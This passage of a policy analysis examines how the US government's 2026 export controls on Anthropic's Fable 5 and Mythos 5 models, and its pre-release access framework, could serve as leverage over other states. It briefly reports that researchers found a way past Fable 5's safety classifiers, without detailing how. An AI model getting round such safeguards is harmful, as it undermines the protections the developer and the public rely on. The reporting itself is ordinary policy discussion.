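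AI developers can also limit military use. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had threatened to use a law that would let it commandeer the model. Gupta reports that OpenAI stepped in within hours of the break. A foreign army in the same dispute could not make such a threat, and its other suppliers might also answer to the US government.

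Gupta also worries about a "soft kill switch", in which a provider quietly slows a service or substitutes a weaker model. She gives no example of a provider doing this to a foreign army. An army could watch for it by running the same test questions every day and recording the speed and accuracy of the answers, though a decline would not prove that anyone had ordered it.

Cloud services also face physical attack. Iranian drones hit AWS data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during the 2026 war, the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. In March Iran named 18 technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, as legitimate targets. If a national provider replaced an American one, Iran might no longer consider the data centre a legitimate target, but it could still strike it.

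Ukraine relied more on American companies to keep government records out of Russia's reach, even though this exposed the records more to American law. A week before the full invasion in February 2022, its parliament allowed ministries to store data in foreign clouds, and the government copied its population, land and tax records there. A Russian missile hit a government data centre early in the war.

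## Government control over who may use a frontier model

Earlier sanctions and contract disputes had cut off particular customers of American cloud companies. In June 2026 the US government restricted specific products instead, ordering Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two models.

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers detect requests to Fable 5 that could help a hacker and pass them to an older, weaker model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to members of Project Glasswing, its invitation-only programme for organisations that find and repair flaws in important software.

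### Three letters in eighteen days

On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS had used the same tool in 2025 to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated outside the United States. Lutnick also threatened criminal penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

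Anthropic says the order took effect immediately, while the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Either way, there would have been too little time to check the citizenship of a very large number of users. Billing addresses would not have been enough, because they show roughly where customers live, and a French engineer living in Boston also counted as foreign. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, so a service that used an older one, as GOV.UK Chat did in its trial, would have kept working.

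Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, which allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. A French citizen working for an approved American electricity company could use Mythos 5 again, but a French electricity company could not. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

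The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, dates the return of public access to 30 June. Some customers on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds may have waited longer, because Anthropic promised only to bring the models back there "as quickly as possible". The controls lasted 18 days, and the outage lasted slightly longer.

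| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public | A small number of Glasswing members |
| 12 June | US government requires a licence for all foreigners | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | US government exempts trusted partners | No customers | More than 100 American organisations |
| 30 June | US government withdraws the controls | No customers until the next day | The same American organisations |
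| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | The public | Approved organisations |

By 30 June, foreigners no longer needed a licence, but Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government over when Glasswing's foreign members and its other American members could get access to Mythos 5. Officials thus kept a say in who used the model after withdrawing the legal order.

### Is answering a question an export?

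The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to restrict exports of goods, software and technology on national security grounds. Part 744 of the department's regulations under the act covers dangerous buyers and uses, so an item that companies can normally export freely may still need a licence if it could end up in, for example, a foreign weapons programme.

Lutnick cited two powers. The first, under the act, allows the department to impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, under section 744.22 of the regulations, allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries. Freifeld reported for Reuters that Lutnick warned of this risk in his letter and named China and Russia.

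American export law also covers some transfers inside the country. If a company in Seattle gives controlled technology to a Canadian engineer on its staff, the law treats this as an export to Canada, known as a deemed export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign national. The Commerce Department had never before claimed that someone who types a question into a model and reads the answer has received such a release.

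The claim is easiest to defend for a model's weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model, so giving them to a foreign employee is probably a release. An order that covered only the weights would have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers and perhaps the copies in data centres abroad, such as Amazon's in Ireland. But it would not have stopped a customer in Paris from using a copy in Virginia, because the weights stay on the server.

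Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers could also count as technology if they contained information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Working code for a cyberattack might qualify, but a recipe or a translated letter would not. Lutnick's order named the two models, not particular kinds of answer.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat ordinary use of a model as a release, because a user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. BIS stated in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and its older advice that cloud computing is not an export supports the same conclusion. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use and so suggests that BIS does not already have it.

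The government's best argument concerns distillation, in which a developer asks another company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, providing access looks more like handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review replies that the regulations exempt a program's object code, the form a computer runs, from the deemed export rule, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

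The order also covered far more people than those connected to the risk Lutnick cited. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence agencies in a few countries, but the licence requirement applied even to civilians such as a schoolteacher in Toronto. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that is-informed letters usually concern sales to particular buyers, often in China, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked whether the department had consulted and given public notice as the act requires for emerging technologies. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that is-informed letters did not need such a review.

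On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government. It argued that the order exceeded every power the government could have relied on, and cited the doctrine that Congress must clearly authorise decisions of great economic or political importance. The government withdrew the order a week later, before any court had ruled on it.

The critics have the better case on the text of the regulations. BIS may have had similar doubts, because its November rule on rented computing power requires a licence to ship the chips, which avoids the question of whether using them from abroad is an export. But these doubts did not protect users in June, and a government that needs only a few weeks of compliance can get it with a legally doubtful order. Anthropic could comply within hours, whereas a lawsuit would have taken weeks or months, and disobeying in the meantime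 risked prosecution.

### Whether the order was necessary

Researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Amazon has several interests in the matter because it has invested in Anthropic, rents it computing power and develops its own AI models. Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had raised concerns. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models.

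The administration presented itself as reluctant to issue the order. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that officials had spent hours on 12 June asking Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that one called export controls a "last resort". David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its product ahead of safety.

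Anthropic said that the bypass exposed only a few minor software flaws and that no tester had found a way to defeat the safeguards broadly. The company later reported that many less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If this is right, the shutdown denied foreign attackers little that they could not get elsewhere.

Anthropic had an obvious reason to play down the danger, but many outside specialists agreed with the company. About 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They wrote that the models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order had taken useful tools away from defenders. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis cites a New York Times report that some officials involved in the decision came to see the document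 behind it as misleading.

The government could answer that it did not know any of this on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic had warned in April that an earlier version of Mythos was too dangerous to release widely, and a serious bypass would have given similar abilities to anyone with an account. A pause of a few days to test the finding would have been reasonable. It is harder to justify 18 days without published evidence, or a restriction that applied to a hospital's security team in Lyon but, by its own terms, not to a criminal in Ohio.

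Anthropic made a modest technical fix by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. Officials had treated the old safeguards as inadequate, but the company says that government researchers tested both the old and the new ones and considered them extraordinarily strong.

Some observers suspected that the June order against Anthropic was revenge. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to allow some military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order, and at first the government reportedly planned nothing similar for other developers. Two weeks later, however, it asked OpenAI to hold back a new model as well. Anthropic received an order and OpenAI only a request, so hostility may have affected how officials treated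 Anthropic, but it probably was not their only motive.

### The kill-switch dispute

Rozenshtein called the practical effect of the order "a global kill switch". He was describing what the US government could do, and did not claim that it had targeted anyone abroad. Many Europeans drew that stronger conclusion. The French AI and Digital Council, a public advisory body, wrote that the threat of a kill switch had materialised. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting.

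At the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, President Macron of France said it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist". According to Newsday (2026), he warned that American AI companies could lose value if their government turned access off like a light switch. He also led talks on giving trusted partners abroad access to the most advanced models.

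Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, shares some of these worries but rejects the idea that the order was a weapon against Europe. Officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, which would have cut off Americans too. When the company refused, they needed a legal power they could use the same day. Emergency economic powers require the president to declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and they exempt informational materials. The Defense Production Act is better suited to ordering a company to produce something than to banning a product. Export controls were available, but they apply only to foreigners. Christakis therefore thinks the order treated foreigners differently because of the law it relied on, not because that was its purpose.

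In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, Reiners (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. He describes the shutdown as a kneejerk response with the only tool available, and points out that a government that wanted to coerce its allies could do so in ways that cost its own companies less.

They are probably right about 12 June. A government that wanted to hurt Europe would not have accepted an outage at home, and it would have asked Europe for something. The second letter fits their account less well. By 26 June the government had had two weeks to decide who should get Mythos 5 back, and it chose only American organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. Officials may have found it quicker to vet organisations they already knew. Even so, foreign defenders had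 to wait, and their own governments could do nothing to get them access sooner.

The episode is strong evidence that the government can cut off access to frontier models, since one department withdrew two of them worldwide in an evening without asking Congress or a court. The next order may be more precise, because Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to let it collect information about users' citizenship and nationality, as HSF Kramer noticed.

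There is no comparable evidence that the United States intended to coerce other states. Lutnick made no demand of any foreign government, and no government made a concession to get the models back. Macron instead promised more money for French AI, which over time would weaken American leverage over France.

The US government won concessions from Anthropic. The company promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable new models, to assign staff and computing power to government testing, and to report serious bypasses quickly. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic had already been working with government testers for nearly two years and might have offered some of these concessions anyway.

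One of these promises also affects foreign users. Anthropic will show the government its reports on misuse of its models before publishing them. It also keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days to study attempts to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic has not said that it will pass a foreign ministry's questions to American officials, but investigators could try to obtain them during those 30 days. This safety measure therefore adds slightly to the panopticon effect.

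### Rationing before release

Access to the strongest models was already limited before the June order. In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, the first version of the model, only to a restricted group because it could find software flaws. By early June the group had grown to about 200 firms, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft. OpenAI gave vetted users different levels of access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work. Both companies were discussing with government agencies who should get access, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

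President Trump turned these discussions into policy on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, published in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to complete three tasks. They were to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and defend against them. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Agencies were also to design a voluntary framework under which developers would show the government a covered model up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and would choose those partners together with the government.

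The order says that trusted partners should strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and it does not mention allies. Its examples of operators who need better tools are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities in the United States. It also rules out using the framework to create a compulsory licence for new models. The president would in any case have needed authority from Congress to create one, as Just Security points out.

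Ten days later Lutnick sent his first letter to Anthropic. When a congressman asked Kessler in July how the government could make the next developer cooperate, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer can still refuse to join the voluntary framework, but it knows BIS may then use those tools. The classified test adds to the pressure because a company can learn whether its model is covered only by dealing with the government, as hightechir observes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*.

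OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first model to go through the new process. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI complied the next day by releasing GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies.

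Accounts of the government's role differ slightly. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) states that the company had shared its partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it told officials who they were. But Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a memo to staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI said publicly that this should not become the normal process, because it kept the best tools from defenders and "global partners", among others.

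The government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the limited release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounted to government approval of a commercial product. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the limited release, had made a similar argument from the right, describing the executive order as an involuntary approval system in practice. That description seems fair for GPT-5.6, though one short delay does not show how officials will treat later models.

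In early August the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework but did not publish it. In a letter of 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked President Trump to release it (ARI, 2026). In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments. That uncertainty matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable 5 before its release. A foreign ministry could not tell whether it was eligible for early access or what would improve its chances.

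On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord under which the companies will adopt internal controls, hire auditors and give their boards oversight of safety, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to the companies to police themselves. The accord may make the models safer, but it is a voluntary agreement between the president and American companies and gives foreign customers no right to use them.

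### What a place on the list is worth

A government that helps choose a model's first users can put pressure on a country without banning anything. Suppose a new model can find flaws in the software that controls electricity grids, and the developer plans to release it to everyone after six weeks. The British grid operator gets early access and starts repairing its systems at once, while the Polish operator has to wait. If an American official then hinted that Poland could join the next list of early users once it dropped a tax on American technology companies, that would be coercion, even though Poland had not lost any access it already had.

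Such a threat would be easier to carry out than the June order. A request to the developer would probably be enough, so officials would not need a licence requirement that a court might strike down. Early access starts with no users and adds them by name, so nobody would have to work out which of a model's users were foreign. American customers would lose nothing. The government could also easily deny that a delay was deliberate by saying that it had not finished checking the applicant.

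Delaying a country's access does less harm than cutting it off completely, but the smaller threat can be more persuasive if the target believes it. Suppose a complete cut-off would do a country 100 units of harm, but its government thinks the chance of one is only 10%, because American companies would lose so much business. By the earlier inequality, conceding reduces the expected harm by at most 10 units. A six-week delay might do only 15 units of harm. But if the delay is 90% likely when the country refuses and 10% likely when it concedes, conceding reduces the expected harm by (0.9 − 0.1) × 15, or 12 units. The promise of access in return for conceding is also more believable, because the country can see within weeks whether its organisations are on the list.

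A wait of a few weeks would make little difference to most services. A ministry that drafts letters with AI can use last month's model. Even in cyber defence, the first users' work helps others, because customers in Warsaw also receive the update when Microsoft or Cisco repairs a flaw that Mythos has found. The Polish operator is at a disadvantage mainly in software that only it uses, which nobody on the American list will check. Longer delays would do more harm, but the harm would be limited because after several months a country could download an open-weight model comparable for many tasks.

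Domestic customers may be pressured first. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one American political party early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the other. A foreign government would have even less recourse than the excluded party, which could at least complain to Congress. There is no public evidence that the United States has asked a foreign government for anything in return for early access, but such a request could easily go unnoticed because the framework is secret and approvals are private.

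## When a threat to withhold access works

No government has publicly conceded anything to keep its access to a frontier model, so judging whether such a threat would work has to start with what each side would lose. The target is better off conceding when *k* < (*p* − *q*) × *L*, the inequality introduced earlier, where *k* is what it loses by conceding, *L* is the harm a cut-off would do, and *p* and *q* are the chances of a cut-off if it refuses and if it concedes. The state making the threat must also be able to bear its own losses, because a cut-off takes customers away from its companies and may provoke retaliation.

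### A year without access

Suppose frontier AI adds 40 billion a year to a middle power's economy, all through American services, and the United States withdraws them for a year. In the first month the country has no replacement and loses a twelfth of the annual benefit, or 3.3 billion. It then gets an open-weight model running that recovers 80% of the benefit, so over the other eleven months it loses another 7.3 billion:

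*L* = (40 × 1/12) + (40 × 11/12 × 0.2) ≈ 10.7 billion

More than two-thirds of the harm comes from the eleven months with a weaker model, and the rest from the month with no model. If refusing carries a 50% chance of a cut-off and conceding carries a 10% chance, the country should accept any demand that costs it less than 4.3 billion (0.4 × 10.7 billion).

Now suppose the country has already set up and tested a fallback that recovers 90% of the benefit from the first day. A year's cut-off would cost it 4 billion, and the largest demand worth accepting would fall to 1.6 billion.

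At a cost of 1 billion a year, the fallback is worth buying only if the chance of a cut-off is above about 15% a year, because it saves 6.7 billion in a year when one happens. Few finance ministries would put the chance of losing access for a whole year that high, given that the June 2026 outage lasted less than three weeks and affected two models.

A government that gives in to threats will seldom lose access, but it still pays for its concessions. Suppose the producer state makes a threat in 30% of years and always demands as much as it can get. A country without a fallback concedes 4.3 billion each time and still loses access in one case out of ten, or 3% of years. A fallback is worth only 0.2 billion a year as insurance against those cut-offs, but it also reduces each concession by 2.7 billion, to 1.6 billion, which saves another 0.8 billion a year. It therefore breaks even when cut-offs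 happen in 3% of years, rather than the 15% required if insurance were its only benefit. It would be worth more if the producer state decided that 1.6 billion was too little to justify a threat.

The 30%, like the other figures here, is made up, and real fallbacks may cost much more or much less than this one. If nobody threatens a country, its fallback serves only as insurance.

### What a cut-off costs the state that orders it

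A producer state loses nothing if its threat succeeds, but if the threat fails, it must either back down or lose business. If the hypothetical country spends 6 billion a year on American AI services, cutting it off for a year would lose American companies those sales. No government would give up 6 billion in sales to extract 1.6 billion unless it also wanted to impress other countries, or its officials cared little about the companies' losses.

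Developers would lose substantial revenue if they cut off foreign customers. About a third of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a report on the company's plans to sell shares to the public. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google handled about 47% of Anthropic's sales, so they would lose money too. The investment research firm Sacra's *Anthropic* puts the company's revenue at $4.6 billion for 2025 and $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. If the foreign share stayed the same, foreign customers paid Anthropic about $11 billion in those nine months.

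Anthropic has promised to spend $69.8 billion in the year from October 2026 under contracts and leases that apply regardless of how many customers it has, so losing every foreign customer could threaten its finances. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the company has told investors that restrictions like those of June could return, last longer or cover more models.

By user count, OpenAI looks even more exposed, though the foreign share of its revenue is probably much smaller than the foreign share of its users. The research firm Sensor Tower estimates that nearly 90% of ChatGPT's users live outside the United States and Canada, which The Information's *OpenAI's International Conundrum* treats as a problem for OpenAI's advertising plans.

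A single middle power accounts for only a small share of this income. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, puts Britain's share of world demand for cloud services at about 3%. If Anthropic's sales followed the same pattern, losing Britain would cost it about $2.4 billion a year at its October 2026 rate of $80 billion. That loss would be noticeable for Anthropic but not for the American economy. A threat against the whole EU would be harder to believe because it would put far more revenue at risk.

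The companies can lobby against a cut-off, though perhaps without much effect. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington the weekend after the June order, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was celebrating his department's break with the company. The controls stayed in place for another two weeks.

### How quickly customers can move

The example assumes that the hypothetical country needs a month to get a replacement running, which may be optimistic. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026 and said in mid-June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work elsewhere. It had money, several months and other American suppliers eager for the contract, and it had an incentive to present the move as a success. If the hypothetical country also needed three months, the harm from a year's cut-off would rise from 10.7 billion to 16 billion.

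Private companies can switch providers more quickly. Many already pay both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new models come out. Sacra reports that Spellbook, a legal software company, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product. Sim and colleagues note that services such as Amazon's Bedrock make switching easier by offering many models through one interface. But all of these moves were between suppliers that the US government could restrict at the same time.

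Changing cloud companies is much harder than changing AI models. Fewer than 1% of British cloud customers switch each year, and 59% of organisations name the difficulty and expense of switching as their main concern about the market. European providers' share of the market has also fallen, from about 26% in 2017 to 10% now. A ministry might replace its model within a week and still be unable to work if the order that cut off the model also covered its cloud account.

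A replacement model makes up for more of the lost capability on some tasks than on others. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes compared Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 with leading closed models on cyberattacks, in tests that Woodward and Rogoyski describe. One test was a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into fully. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, about 60% of the 28.5 that the leading American models completed. It finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, about 15% of the rate for the strongest closed models, which finished in six or seven. In another test, the models tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best closed models were able to run their own code, the most serious outcome, on about 20 of the flaws, and Kimi K3 did so on none.

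The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have lost less than these results imply. Moonshot has also released a stronger model since then. Even so, if an economy recovers 80% on average, a security team within it could still recover almost nothing.

The harm also grows as people come to rely on AI for more of their work. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times what it had been a year earlier. But revenue measures what customers pay, and they may lose far more or far less than that if the service stops. Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told the podcast host Tom Reed that a lead of a few months in research may matter little while a new material still takes two years to reach the production line. He argued that the advantage could compound if AI sped up factories as well as laboratories, because whoever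 was ahead would always be building on a better product.

### Why a promise of restraint matters

Strong states succeed in coercing others only about a third of the time, according to *The Art of Coercion*, Brown University's summary of a book by the political scientist Reid Pauly. He thinks the usual problem is that targets expect to be punished even if they comply. He calls this the assurance dilemma in his concluding chapter, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*. The steps a state takes to make its threats convincing tend to make its promises less convincing.

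Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested a similar argument on 1,028 Americans. Each read about an imaginary crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. The researchers varied which country was militarily stronger in the region and whether China had kept to an earlier deal with Vietnam or pressed for more.

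Members of the public imagining a naval crisis were more willing to accept China's demand when they believed both its threat and its promise of peaceful relations. When China was stronger in the scenario, they found the threat more believable and the promise less so. They found the promise more believable when China had kept to its earlier deal. Ministers deciding about software contracts may reason differently, but it makes sense that greater strength would make the promise less believable, since a stronger state can more easily come back with another demand.

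The invented example shows how much this matters. If refusing always carries a 50% chance of a cut-off, the largest demand worth accepting depends on the chance that remains after conceding:

| Chance of a cut-off after conceding | Largest demand without a fallback | Largest demand with a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.3 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 30% | 2.1 billion | 0.8 billion |
| 50% | Nothing | Nothing |

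Doubt about the promise can therefore protect a country about as well as a fallback does, and for free, but it doesn't limit the harm if access is cut off.

Foreign governments have reasons to doubt that the United States would keep a deal on AI access. It abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule within four months of issuing it, and its ban on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip after three. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, reports that the United States often does not come across as a credible long-term partner. The memo draws partly on a workshop held five days after the June 2026 order against Anthropic, when opinion may have been unusually unfavourable. An American official who wanted concessions from allies would first have to persuade them that the current administration would still honour the deal in six months, and that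 the next one would too.

Allies might be the easiest targets. In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Daniel Drezner argued that governments concede more readily to a friend because they expect fewer future disputes and worry less that the friend will use the concession against them. Rivals resist even when resisting hurts them, because each concession makes the next dispute harder to win. If he is right, American threats to withhold AI access would work better on Canada or Germany than on a hostile state, but they would also damage the friendly relations they depend on.

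### What middle powers could withhold in return

A middle power can also make a cut-off less likely by threatening to retaliate. In the example without a fallback, if this lowered the chance of a cut-off after a refusal from 50% to 30%, the largest demand worth accepting would fall from 4.3 billion to 2.1 billion.

The Netherlands and South Korea have the most obvious means of retaliating against a US cut-off, because they could ban exports of ASML's lithography machines and Korean memory chips. Either ban would take months or years to hurt the United States, so threatening one might discourage a long cut-off, but imposing one would not end a short cut-off.

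Carrying out such a threat also weakens later ones. The Stanford memo warns that a country may be able to exploit a position in the supply chain only once before its customers find other suppliers. Japan's experience supports this. In July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers need, though it cited security as the reason. The chipmakers found other sources, particularly for hydrogen fluoride, which they use to etch and clean chips. Japan lifted the controls in 2023, after relations had improved.

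Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* argues that countries that lead the world in some part of the AI supply chain are the least likely to face coercion. The Dutch case is evidence against this, since ASML's monopoly is why American officials spent years pressing the Netherlands to restrict exports to China.

Minerals give most middle powers less leverage than their deposits suggest. China has about 90% of the world's capacity to refine rare earths, so it could threaten foreign factories with a shortage within weeks, as it did in 2025. A country that only mines the ore would have to build refineries before it could do the same.

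Electricity is scarcer than it used to be. The International Energy Agency expects data centres' consumption to rise from 415 terawatt-hours a year to 945 by 2030, and countries with cheap power, such as Norway or Brazil, can attract American companies that cannot get enough at home. A host government could refuse permission for the next data centre or raise the price of power. Turning off the power to an existing data centre would also cut off the local hospitals and businesses that use its services, and the company could build its next site elsewhere.

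Access to a large market is more useful as leverage, because developers need foreign revenue to pay for their computers. Under a law called the Anti-Coercion Instrument, the EU can restrict foreign companies' access to public contracts and other business if their government tries to coerce a member state. Banning American models would also harm European users, so the EU would probably do better to restrict something it can easily buy elsewhere. Britain could threaten much less on its own, because it accounts for only about 3% of world cloud demand.

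The United States can retaliate against a threat to withhold access in unrelated fields. Leicht warned that if allies tried to build their own frontier model, Washington might respond with tariffs, an end to intelligence sharing and pressure over Ukraine. A Dutch ban on lithography exports could provoke the same response. Leicht didn't think any clever AI policy could solve the problem, because countries would need more geopolitical leverage in general.

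Sim and colleagues advise governments to hold their strongest positions in reserve within alliances, as a deterrent rather than a routine weapon. Several countries acting together could threaten more than any one of them, and the United States would find it harder to retaliate against all of them. But Washington could offer one member a separate deal, and the Stanford memo predicts that it will if middle powers try to build a joint alternative to American and Chinese technology.

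### The United States as a target

Farrell and Newman's original theory was mostly about what the United States could do to others. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, their 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, they argued that the United States now faces the same kind of threat. In an extract Farrell published in Programmable Mutter, they described the United States scaling back its own threats to persuade adversaries not to cripple vital parts of its economy. Their main evidence was China's control of rare earths. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in June 2025 that American industry depended on potential adversaries "who can hold it over our head".

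They compared the situation to the spread of nuclear weapons, when American governments lost their monopoly and responded by building up expertise and long-term strategy. They argued that the Trump administration was doing the opposite by dismissing the officials who understood these networks and trading away long-term advantages for quick deals.

The reported retreat came after pressure from China, and Canada or Kenya might not get the same result. Middle powers may even be worse off, because both Washington and Beijing can now put pressure on them.

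Farrell also questioned the reasoning behind the chip controls. By his account, Biden officials accepted the loss of Chinese sales and goodwill because they believed that whoever first built AI able to improve itself would gain an overwhelming lead. If so, using up American leverage over chips would hardly matter. Farrell doubted that such AI was close, but AI has advanced very quickly since. He also doubted that the United States could keep control of the technology, and that doubt has held up better because Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier.

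The theory explains who can interrupt a network much better than it explains who will give in. A country that depends on a service may have little reason to give in if it can replace the service in a week, or if the supplier depends just as much on the country. These cases count against the claim in Just Security's article that "the mere fact of dependence creates leverage", which goes further than the theory does. Sim and colleagues criticise governments for treating every foreign technology as a security threat, which wastes money on dependencies that matter little. They recommend no special measures for a concentrated supply that the country could manage without. That advice would probably apply to a chatbot that answers questions about tax forms, but not to a tool that protects the electricity grid.

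### Why Europe built Galileo

European governments spent about €10 billion on Galileo, their own satellite navigation system, although the United States had never cut off their access to GPS. In May 2000 the United States stopped adding a deliberate error to the civilian GPS signal that could put a position out by as much as 100 metres. When EU transport ministers approved Galileo's development in March 2002, the free service available to Europeans was better than it had ever been.

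American officials tried to stop Galileo. In December 2001 the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European defence ministers that its signals could interfere with those the US military planned to use. The United States wanted to be able to jam other countries' navigation in a war zone without losing its own. In 2004 the EU agreed to change Galileo's open signal so that the United States could still do this, so Galileo never fully protected its users from being denied navigation by the United States.

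Three years later the United States gave an unusually strong assurance by announcing that its next generation of GPS satellites would lack the equipment to add the deliberate error. A future president could not reverse that by signing an order, although the military could still jam the signal in a particular region. Europe still went ahead with its own system, Galileo. When private investors refused to carry the risk in 2007, the EU funded it with public money, and the first services began in December 2016.

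Europe was unlikely to lose access to GPS, but the harm would have been very large because aircraft, mobile networks and banks rely on its position or time signals. Galileo, Europe's alternative, took more than a decade to build, so Europe could not wait for a threat before starting. Even with GPS available, Galileo has given work to European space companies, and phones get a more accurate position by using both systems. When a fault stopped Galileo for about a week in July 2019, most people did not notice because their devices kept using GPS.

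Allies can withdraw such a service from each other. Britain later lost access to Galileo's encrypted service for governments and armed forces when it left the EU. It considered building its own system, at an estimated cost of £3 billion to £5 billion, but dropped the idea in 2020.

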